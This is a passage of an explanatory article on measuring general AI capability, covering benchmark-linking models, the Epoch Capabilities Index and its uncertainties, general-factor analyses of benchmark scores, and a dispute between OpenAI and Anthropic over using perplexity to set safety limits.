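where σ is the logistic curve from the first section and a is how sharply the question separates weaker students from stronger ones. Ability and difficulty share a unit, so a student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of getting it right.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the same curve to whole benchmarks:

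score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's latent (unobserved) capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, as in the first section. The slope α sets how fast the score rises with capability, and depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used average scores because results on individual questions are unavailable for many benchmarks.

### Comparing two models through a third

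Suppose that tests A and B both have a slope of 1, and A has difficulty 0. Model Z takes both tests and scores 88% on A and 50% on B. With a slope of 1, the formula rearranges to

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score))

For Z's score on A, this gives ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99, so Z has a capability of about 2. Since Z scores 50% on B, B has difficulty 2. Model X takes only A and scores 50%, which puts it at 0. Model Y takes only B and scores 73%, which puts it one unit above B's difficulty, at 3. Y is therefore 3 units above X, although they have no test in common. The formula also predicts the scores they would have got on the tests they missed, shown here in brackets:

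| Model | Score on A | Score on B | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | (12%) | 0 |
| Z | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| Y | (95%) | 73% | 3 |

All of this depends on Z. If each test has 198 questions, as GPQA-Diamond does, sampling noise gives the 3-unit gap a standard error of about 0.34. Noise in Z's two scores alone would give a standard error of 0.26. Linking a third test through another single model would add a similar amount of noise.

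The example also assumes that we know B's slope, which we can't work out from Z's scores alone. If the slope were 2, Z's score of 50% would still put B at 2, but Y would be at 2.5, only half a unit higher. If the slope were 0.5, Y would be at 4. We can find the slope by using a second model tested on both benchmarks. A model that scores 73% on A has a capability of 1, so it should score 12% on B if B's slope is 2, 27% if it is 1 and 38% if it is 0.5.

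### Fitting 179 models at once

Ho and colleagues' dataset has 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch AI ran five benchmarks itself with a consistent set-up. Results for the other 33 came from outside sources, which often used different harnesses for different models. The benchmarks date from 2016 to mid-2025, and the researchers dropped any model with results on three or fewer of them.

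They also left out agents built specifically for SWE-bench Verified, since these have few other results and their capability estimates would be unrepresentative. If a model had scores under several evaluation settings, they kept the highest, which introduces a small best-of-n effect.

A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the scores. It does this by least squares, with a small penalty on large values that statisticians call regularisation. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* writes the quantity to minimise as

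Σ (predicted score − observed score)² + 0.1/(M + 2B − 2) · (Σ (α² + D²) + Σ C²)

for M models and B benchmarks. With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, the divisor is 253. Raising a model's capability from 2 to 3 then adds as much to the total as missing one of its scores by 4.4 percentage points, so the penalty has little effect on a model with several scores in the middle of the range. It matters for a model with perfect scores on everything it took, because the best fit would otherwise be an infinite capability.

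The scale's zero and unit are still undetermined. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because only the differences enter the formula. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the zero and the unit by giving one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, as the example did with test A. The choice of benchmark is arbitrary, and so are the zero and the unit.

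On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. Ho and colleagues suggest using the gap between familiar models like these to judge the size of other gaps. For example, the reasoning model o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4. This makes the numbers easier to interpret, but it is little help in predicting what a model two such jumps beyond GPT-5 could do.

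The researchers also tried converting capability into METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. They fitted the conversion on about 60% of the models with known horizons and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and each extra unit of capability corresponded to a horizon about 40 times as long. Of the 38 benchmarks, 18 shared enough models with METR's data to attempt the same conversion from their scores, which explained a median of 62% of the variation. FrontierMath scores explained 97%, but on only about ten models.

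The fitted curves also reproduce the benchmark scores fairly well. They explain an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. But the program used these same scores to choose the curves, so this is a weaker test than predicting new ones. Some of the errors follow a pattern because developers specialise. Claude models, for example, do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified.

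Each of the paper's error bars shows how far a model's estimated capability can move before the total error rises by 5%. This indicates how tightly the data constrain the estimate, but it doesn't give a range with a stated probability of containing the true value.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index rescales the original scores linearly so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. By the paper's estimates, one original unit equals roughly 24 to 29 ECI points, depending on which of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet we use. Epoch AI reports that a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index came out. This is consistent with the paper's conversion, in which a doubling takes 0.19 original units, or about 4.5 to 5.5 points.

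The index has no maximum. In theory, 10 points represent the same improvement anywhere on it, but this depends on how well the assumed logistic curve holds. A single index value also corresponds to very different scores on different tests. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 mini at medium effort has an index value of 142. It scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 19% on FrontierMath.

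Slopes differ a lot as well. Epoch AI's documentation compares ARC-AGI with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The blog post *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in test design. If all the questions are equally hard, the benchmark is very sensitive to small differences between models near that level but useless for comparing models well above or below it. Varying the difficulty covers a wider range of models but leaves few questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

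In November 2026 Epoch AI replaced least squares with a Bayesian model. It did so to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly, according to its *Alexander Barry* page, named for the head of the team behind the index. The new method uses the same curve but produces many plausible sets of parameter values, given the scores and some broad starting assumptions, instead of a single best value for each parameter. It removes the ambiguities by making the difficulties add up to 0 and the slopes multiply to 1. Epoch AI then converts each set to the 130–150 scale and publishes each model's average with a 90% interval.

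Comparing two models directly is useful when their intervals overlap. In Epoch AI's data on record-setting models, o1 has a value of 142.7 (interval 140.9 to 143.7) and the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro has 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). If the errors were independent, there would be about an 88% chance that Gemini was really ahead. But the errors may well be related, because the same uncertain difficulties and slopes affect both models. With the new method, one can count how often Gemini comes out ahead across the plausible sets.

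The Bayesian model also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. If μ is the expected score and s is the benchmark's noise at a score of 50%, it assumes that

standard deviation = 2s · √(μ(1 − μ))

Noise shrinks near 0% and 100%, but the curve relating capability to score flattens there even faster, so extreme scores measure capability less precisely. For example, with ARC-AGI's slope and an assumed noise of 10 percentage points at a score of 50%, a capability estimate from a single score has a standard deviation of about 1.9 index points at 50%, 4.4 at 95%, and 9.6 at 99%.

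This is presumably why Epoch AI tightened its entry rule. A model used to need results on at least four benchmarks, and now at least four of its normalised scores must fall between 10% and 90%. A model that qualifies keeps its other scores too. Epoch AI's *Overview* reports 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI is still adding more. It looks for tests that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, and adds older ones to extend the range. It leaves out benchmarks that produce Elo ratings because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

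The two anchor models have no interval because their values are fixed by definition. The intervals of all the other models include the uncertainty about the distance between the anchors, which affects models far from the anchors most. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had an index value of 166, 16 points above GPT-5. If the true distance between the anchors were 10% larger than estimated, that lead would shrink to 14.5 points.

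New results can also slightly change the values of models that nobody has retested, because the fit uses all the data at once. Anyone who wants to check an old forecast against the index should therefore keep a copy of the values the forecast used.

Some of the problems with individual benchmarks carry over to the index. Part of the data comes from developers' own reports, which may include only flattering results. Epoch AI tries to offset this with its own tests and with independent leaderboards that publish every result. It also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, tune more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, the index understates how far behind these models are.

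### Missing links, new tests and split benchmarks

Linking fails if no model connects two groups of tests, and the software may give no warning. Without Z in the earlier example, the data don't show how much harder B is than A, only that Y's capability is one unit above B's difficulty. The least-squares program still returns an answer because the penalty on large values pulls the estimates towards zero. With both slopes held at 1, it gives B a difficulty of −0.5 and Y a capability of 0.5. Y's lead over X falls from 3 units to half a unit, even though the fit to the remaining scores is perfect.

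In practice, sets of results are usually connected by too few scores, rather than by none. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web summary of Anthropic's evaluation of its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes an internal version of the index with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few scores connect these to Epoch AI's public data, so the internal values are not directly comparable with the published ones. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its index value less certain.

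New and very hard benchmarks have the opposite problem, because nearly all scores are close to zero. Suppose the best model has a capability of 2.5 and scores 2% on a new test. That fits a difficulty of 6.4 if the slope is 1, 3.8 if it is 3, and 3.3 if it is 5. A slightly weaker model, at 2.3, should score 1.6%, 1.1% or 0.7%, respectively. A least-squares fit can barely distinguish such similar scores, but a slope of 5 would mean the benchmark is almost within reach, while a slope of 1 would put it nearly four GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps away.

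Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the newest benchmarks are somewhat too high for this reason. A forecaster who used the distance between the best model and a new benchmark to predict when AI will master it would therefore predict too late a date. The estimate should improve once a few models reach the steep part of the curve, but the forecast is less useful by then.

Estimates also depend on how researchers group questions into benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty doubles its weight without adding any data. If a model scores 73% on both benchmark A (difficulty 0) and benchmark B (difficulty 2), its score on A implies a capability of 1 and its score on B implies 3. With the difficulties held fixed, least squares gives an estimate of 2.74, which is closer to 3 because B's expected score changes much faster with capability at that level than A's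 does. Splitting A into two tests, with the model scoring 73% on each, lowers the estimate to 2.47, while splitting B instead raises it from 2.74 to 2.87.

Nash averaging would have prevented the copied benchmarks from changing the result. The Bayesian version of the index would not have, since it also treats every score as separate evidence. Exact duplicates are rare, but several mathematics tests of the same skills act as partial copies. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their set of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

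They regard a fit to individual questions as a promising next step. Splitting a benchmark would then make no difference, because the questions and answers would be the same. The least-squares fit gives MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions the same total weight for each model as GPQA-Diamond's 198, and a question-level fit would not. But developers would have to publish far more detailed results. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, also cites simulations in which question-level estimates became unstable when there were few models or the models were too similar.

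### An audit of two links

Costa's paper, an audit of the public evidence up to 12 August 2026, tests how well two pairs of benchmarks actually link. In each pair, one test is a successor to the other. The method is to take the models with results on both and fit a straight line:

new score = intercept + β · old score

with both scores first converted to a suitable scale, such as logarithms. If β is 1, the new version is a simple shift, so adding a constant turns old scores into new ones. If β is anything else, the new version also stretches or compresses the differences between models.

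The first pair is versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's time horizon, which have seven systems in common. On a logarithmic scale, β is 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. Two models whose horizons differ by a factor of 2 on the old version differ by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. For the same models, a trend that doubles every 7 months on the old version would double every 5.8 months on the new one. Leaving out any one system gives a β between 1.126 and 1.275, so no single system explains why β is above 1. However, seven systems is a very small sample, and the lower end of the confidence interval is close to 1.

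The second pair is MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, with six systems in common. Here the answer depends on the scale:

| Scale for the scores | β |
|---|---|
| Log-odds (logit) | 0.976 |
| Probit, a similar S-shaped conversion | 1.043 |
| Raw percentages | 1.312 |
| Logarithms | 1.984 |

The new test looks like a simple shift on the two scales designed for percentages, but not on the others. Costa warns against concluding that the tests measure the same thing, because MMLU-Pro has different questions, offers more answer options and requires more reasoning.

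If both benchmarks follow the logistic curve in Ho and colleagues' model, the β in the log-odds result is the new benchmark's slope divided by the old one's. A β other than 1 is not a problem in itself, because the model gives every benchmark its own slope. The program just needs enough AI models tested on both benchmarks to estimate the slopes accurately.

Six or seven shared models are too few to detect small departures from 1. Costa's two comparisons had the usual 80% chance of detecting a departure only if it was at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 models in the METR comparison and about 23 in the MMLU one, assuming the same noise and a similar spread of scores. Choosing models from across the whole range would reduce these numbers considerably, because doubling the spread in a regression like this one helps about as much as quadrupling the number of models.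 Costa therefore recommends running a chosen panel of older and newer models from several developers on both versions of a benchmark whenever it changes.

In Ho and colleagues' dataset, many pairs of benchmarks probably have fewer than 23 to 31 models in common. The average benchmark has results for 35 of the 179 models. If those models were chosen at random, two benchmarks would share about seven. Benchmarks from the same period will share more, and those from different periods fewer. The joint fit only partly makes up for this by also linking benchmarks indirectly through other benchmarks. Long comparisons, such as between a model from 2023 and one from 2026, depend on several links in a row.

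Sources of results can overlap as little as benchmarks do. METR supplied 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative results. These all share tasks and methods, so comparing them can't reveal any bias in METR's approach. Only seven of the audit's 62 systems have both a time horizon and an estimate of training compute. The systems were selected, so these proportions don't describe the whole field. Costa concludes that any forecast with a date is partly a claim about the measuring instruments, including their versions and the links between them.

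### Human test-takers on the same scale

A number like 2.65 would mean more if we knew where people were on the scale. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* tries to find out by entering groups of people into Ho and colleagues' dataset as if they were AI models. Their scores come from published studies:

| Group | Estimated capability | Some of the scores behind it |
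|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 88.4% on ScienceQA, 34.5% on MMLU |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 96.8% on GSM8K, 40% on MATH Level 5, 21.9% on GPQA-Diamond |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 81.2% and 69.7% on GPQA-Diamond, 89.8% on MMLU |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 35% on FrontierMath, 79.6% on PRBench Finance |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 90% on MATH Level 5, 90% on GeoBench |

In this version, GPT-5 was the strongest model, scoring 2.81, between the single expert and the committee. This score differs from the paper's 2.65 because the lab changed the set of benchmarks and the zero point. GPT-6 Astra's 16-point lead over GPT-5 on the public index equals more than half a unit, so by a very rough estimate it would score well above the committee.

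The human values rest on very little data. Most groups have only two to four scores, from studies with different time limits, incentives and access to tools. The 40% on MATH Level 5 comes from one computer science PhD student, and the top performer's 90% from one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts' MMLU score is an estimate from the paper that introduced the benchmark. The committee's 79.6% on PRBench Finance is the rate at which experts agreed with each other, not a score on the test.

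The lab extended the trend of the best models and expected them to reach the top performers' level around October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. That interval leaves out uncertainty about the top performers' level, which could easily matter more than uncertainty in the trend. The lab points out that matching experts on closed-ended questions doesn't mean a model can do their jobs.

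With all 38 benchmarks included, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert. To get a sensible order, the lab had to remove eight benchmarks, including WinoGrande, HellaSwag and ARC-AGI. Most of the eight are easy for people but were hard for AI. The fit estimates difficulty mainly from AI models' scores, so it rated these tests as hard and placed people who passed them high on the scale. This raised the average human most, because researchers had mostly given the easy tests to ordinary people and the scientific ones to specialists.

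The lab then filled some of the gaps by assuming that generalists and experts would score 100% wherever average people had scored above 90%. Most of the expert groups moved back above the average human, but the average human's value was still too high. The lab attributes this to the lack of scores for ordinary people on hard benchmarks. More data would probably correct the order of the human groups, but it would not fix the comparison between people and AI. Under the formula, whoever has the higher capability should do better on every benchmark, so no pair of values can describe a person who beats a model at visual puzzles but loses to it on graduate-level science.

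## Whether one number can represent capability

A single scale works better for comparing AI models with each other than for comparing them with people, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the rest. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people: those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on very different ones. He proposed that one general ability, which he called *g*, contributed to all the scores.

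### A general component and a second one

Principal component analysis measures how much of the variation in a set of scores one number can capture. A chart can show each model as a dot, with its coding score on one axis and its mathematics score on the other. If the two scores rise together, the dots form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along it is a weighted sum of its two scores. The second component is at right angles to the first and captures the remaining variation, such as whether a model is better at coding than its overall level would suggest. With 12 benchmarks, there are 12 axes and up to 12 components, each capturing as much of the remaining variation as possible.

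If we rescale n benchmarks to have the same spread, and every pair has the same positive correlation r, then

first component's share of the variance = (1 + (n − 1)r)/n

For two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8, the share is 90%. For ten unrelated benchmarks, it is only 10%.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham applied this method to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, using benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance. All its weights were positive, and the larger ones were similar in size, from 0.30 for GPQA-Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so the component is close to a plain average.

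The second component was only borderline significant when Burnham compared it with components from random data. These benchmarks had the largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight in second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
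| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very difficult mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Physics problems in pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

A model with a high value is better at working as an agent, and worse at vision and mathematics, than its overall level would suggest. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

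Many models had no scores on many of the benchmarks, so Burnham filled each gap with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models. This probably makes the data look more one-dimensional than they are, because a filled-in score can't differ much from the scores of similar models. It may also exaggerate the similarity between models from the same company.

The prediction errors in Ho and colleagues' one-number model, which did not fill in missing scores, also suggest that AI models differ in ways one number doesn't capture. On SWE-bench Verified, the model predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks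 with images.

Burnham describes two possible explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Burnham takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

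The difference matters for forecasts. In the contingent world, every gain on every benchmark requires deliberate investment, and general progress lasts only as long as that investment does. A capability index could then rise steadily for years and still poorly predict performance on a task that no developer has worked on. Burnham suggests testing a wide range of models on something unusual to see whether the results follow the general component. Outsiders would struggle to choose such a test because they don't know what was in a model's training data, and so can't tell what is unusual for it.

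### Whether the general factor lasts

Benchmarks correlate partly because models improve over time. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which inflates correlations between benchmarks that cover long periods. Suppose that, among models released in the same year, coding and vision scores are unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. If both averages rise by 10 points a year, the correlation across four years of models is 0.83, and the first principal component captures 92% of the variance. This high correlation shows that newer models are better at both skills, but it does not show whether a model that codes better than others released the same year is also better at vision.

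In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tried to separate this effect from a real general factor. His dataset covers 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, with more than half of the scores missing. Eight benchmarks had enough overlap to compare, and all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, averaging 0.82. He then calculated how much of the variance the first component captured for the 19 models with results on all of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA-Diamond. To remove the effect of time, he fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed the deviations from it. He also analysed two shorter periods separately.

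| Models included | Number of models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 90% |
| All, with the time trend removed | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

The general factor remains after correcting for time. All ten correlations were still positive, averaging 0.71. Krakauer also cites an earlier analysis of 591 language models in which a general factor explained about 66% of the variance. In human test scores, a first component typically explains 40–60%.

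The "fall" in the title is much less certain. Krakauer attributes the drop from 92% to 77% to specialisation, as developers moved from training ever larger models of one kind to using different designs and training methods. But with seven models, a single correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.46 to 0.99, and averaging ten correlations from the same seven models doesn't narrow that by much. The first period is 13 months long and the second only six, so improvement over time probably inflates the first figure more. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the periods. As models approach a benchmark's ceiling, more of the difference between their scores is noise, which lowers correlations even without specialisation.

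For models released after September 2024, the share falls to 64%, but that figure comes from four models on four benchmarks, too few for a significance test. Krakauer calls the result provisional. In every group large enough to test, the first component was significant and the second was not.

He also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs between skills. After he removed the first component from the scores of the 19 models, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. But the five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so each model's five remaining scores have to add up to roughly zero. That forces the average correlation to be about −1/4, so the average is not evidence of a trade-off. The individual pairs are more informative. MATH and GPQA-Diamond still had a correlation of 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval 0.53,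 which suggests that difficult reasoning and routine execution are partly separate. However, the correlation between MATH and GPQA-Diamond was 0.92 in the first period and 0.13 in the second, so these groupings may not be stable.

### What twenty agreeing benchmarks are worth

Suppose 20 benchmarks all show faster progress this year than last. This looks like 20 confirmations, but the benchmarks may share a reason for being wrong. Let each benchmark's growth rate differ from the true rate of progress by an error with standard deviation s, and let the errors on any two benchmarks have a correlation of r. The average over n benchmarks then has a variance of

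s² · (1 + (n − 1)r)/n

An average over m independent benchmarks would have a variance of s²/m. If we set the two equal, we get the effective number of benchmarks:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

With 20 benchmarks and r = 0.3, this is 20/6.7, or about 3. Adding more of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r:

| Correlation between errors | 5 benchmarks | 20 benchmarks | 100 benchmarks | Upper limit |
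|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If the errors on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of 20 independent benchmarks has a standard error of 1.1 points. With r = 0.3, it is 2.9 points. One further benchmark with unrelated errors would be worth more than 80 further benchmarks like the first 20. (Near-copies of a task, which distort rankings, are the extreme case, with a correlation close to 1.)

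The r in this formula is the correlation between the benchmarks' errors, not between their scores. Two benchmarks may agree because both measure ability accurately, but they may also agree because they share errors. Many benchmarks use questions with short answers that a program can check, so a training method that suits such questions will raise scores on all of them, whether or not it helps with work that is hard to check. Benchmarks may also share errors because of how they become popular. Burnham suspects that they get more attention when the best models do badly on them, and if so, the popular ones will tend to test the same things that current models find difficult.

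We can't tell from the scores how much of the correlation is shared ability and how much is shared error. In the worst case, all of it is error, and the effective number of independent tests is 1 divided by the first component's share of the variance, or about 2 for Burnham's data and 1.1 for Krakauer's five benchmarks. The true number is presumably higher. A strong general component is an argument for summarising benchmarks in one number, but also a reason not to treat that number as though dozens of independent tests supported it.

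### The units of a capability scale

Even if one number can rank models correctly, the distances between their scores may not mean much. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, compares the Epoch Capabilities Index to IQ. Psychologists define the IQ scale so that the step from 115 to 130 is as large as the step from 85 to 100, but the two steps needn't be the same increase in intelligence. According to the essay, the index has the same problem, because modelling assumptions determine its intervals. The index measures a tendency to score highly on benchmarks, which is related to capability but not identical to it.

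The same benchmark results can fit different capability scales. In Ho and colleagues' formula, the odds of success are e^(α(C − D)). If we define a new capability K = e^C and a new difficulty H = e^D, the odds become (K/H)^α. The predictions for every model and benchmark stay the same, so no benchmark result could be evidence for one scale over the other. But models at 0, 1 and 2 on the old scale are at 1, 2.7 and 7.4 on the new one, so progress that is steady on the old scale accelerates on the new one.

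Whether AI progress is linear, or one model was twice as big an improvement as another, depends partly on the scale. But the order of the models is the same on both scales, and so is the date at which a trend reaches a given model's level, if the forecaster converts the whole curve rather than fitting a new straight line. A change in pace means more if it appears in a quantity with its own unit, such as hours or money.

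Ho and colleagues agree that one number can't fully capture capability. They used one because methods for combining benchmarks were largely untested, and they wanted to see whether the simplest version would be informative. The combined measure predicts METR's time horizons, which have a natural unit, better than GPQA-Diamond scores do (85% of the variation explained, against 75%). Predictions from SWE-bench Verified or LiveBench scores alone were worse than guessing the average. Six single benchmarks did better than the combined measure, but each had at most 13 data points, about half as many as the combined measure.

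This is a reasonable defence of the index as a summary, because the index carries information about a measure that wasn't used to fit it. It is a weaker defence of the units, because a logarithmic link between capability and time horizon happens to make the relationship linear, and someone who preferred K to C could use a different link.

### Capability profiles

The obvious alternative to one number is a profile, with separate values for skills such as coding, mathematics and vision. The usual formula extends the one for a single capability:

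score = σ(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ + … + a_k C_k − d)

A model's capability can be described by k values, C₁ to C_k, one for each type of capability. Each benchmark then has a weight for each type and an overall difficulty, d. A video benchmark, for example, might have a large weight for vision and a small one for coding. Unlike a single value, a set of values can describe specialised models, as well as people whose strengths differ from those of AI.

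The cost is in data. With every skill added, Ho and colleagues' 1,324 scores would have to determine many more quantities:

| Skills in the profile | Quantities to estimate | Scores per quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 466 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 886 | 1.5 |

Models in that dataset have 7.4 scores on average, and some have only four. A four-skill profile can fit four scores perfectly, which leaves no other scores to check it against. If none of those four tests involves images, the model's value for vision will come almost entirely from the assumptions built into the fit.

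Profiles are also harder to interpret than a single number. The data don't determine the axes, because a profile of "coding" and "mathematics" fits exactly as well as one of "overall level" and "coding relative to mathematics". Analysts have to choose the axes themselves, for example by deciding in advance which benchmarks belong to which skill. Profiles often don't provide a ranking either. If one model scores 3 for coding and 1 for vision, and another scores 2 for both, neither is better in general, so ranking them requires choosing how much weight to give each skill.

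The level of detail needed depends on the forecast. For predicting when AI could take over most of a programmer's work, coding ability is a more useful measure than the general index, even if its value is less certain, because a rise in the index might come from vision or science. For a broad comparison between a model from 2023 and one from 2026, the gap in general capability is so large that specialisation makes little difference. An easy compromise is to publish the single value along with the benchmarks where a model's results differ most from what that value predicts. This would have shown that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was better at fixing software than its overall level suggested, without requiring anyone to estimate a full profile.

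### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure of general capability that doesn't use benchmark tasks at all. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. To measure perplexity, researchers run the model on N tokens of text that it has not trained on and calculate

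log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of log-perplexity, which is also called loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Pretraining loss is the loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

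Pachocki reported the values for OpenAI's models on the company's internal code. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a more recent model) | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
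| 0.68–0.70 (not yet reached) | 2.0 | Further abilities that nobody can name in advance |

Benchmarks for GPT-2 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, but researchers have used perplexity throughout. Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Each limit could be passed only with adequate safeguards. They called perplexity the closest approximation to a model's IQ and wanted to use it alongside other evaluations. Neither proposal included a number for the first limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*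 reports that Microsoft's AI chief doubted whether different companies' scores were comparable.

Log-perplexity figures from different companies are not comparable as they stand, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose a model has a log-perplexity of 0.91 on a text of 1,000 tokens, a total of 910. If a different tokenizer divides the same text into 920 tokens, and the model predicts the whole text equally well, the value is 910/920, or 0.99. That difference of 0.08 is as large as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, passes on a concern that OpenAI's own chart may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this, but companies would still need to agree on a text that none of them had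 trained on.

Perplexity has no natural unit of capability either. Text is never fully predictable, so perplexity has an unknown floor above zero. An improvement from 0.80 to 0.76 removes a fifth of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but two-fifths if it is 0.70. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to correspond to larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection to using it for limits is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems, write code and act as assistants. He compared loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.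 The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives these figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their index values span 22 points. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, with index values of 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity.

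Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. He and Kaplan disagree about how much this matters. Pachocki sees pretraining as the source of a model's abilities and later training as drawing them out. On that view, perplexity indicates what a model could eventually do, and a limit on perplexity also limits abilities that nobody has yet drawn out or tested. Recent models give this view some support. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an unreleased Anthropic model from November had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher index value than the company's best public model. But if later training can add 22 points without changing the loss, developers could make models far more capable without approaching the limit.

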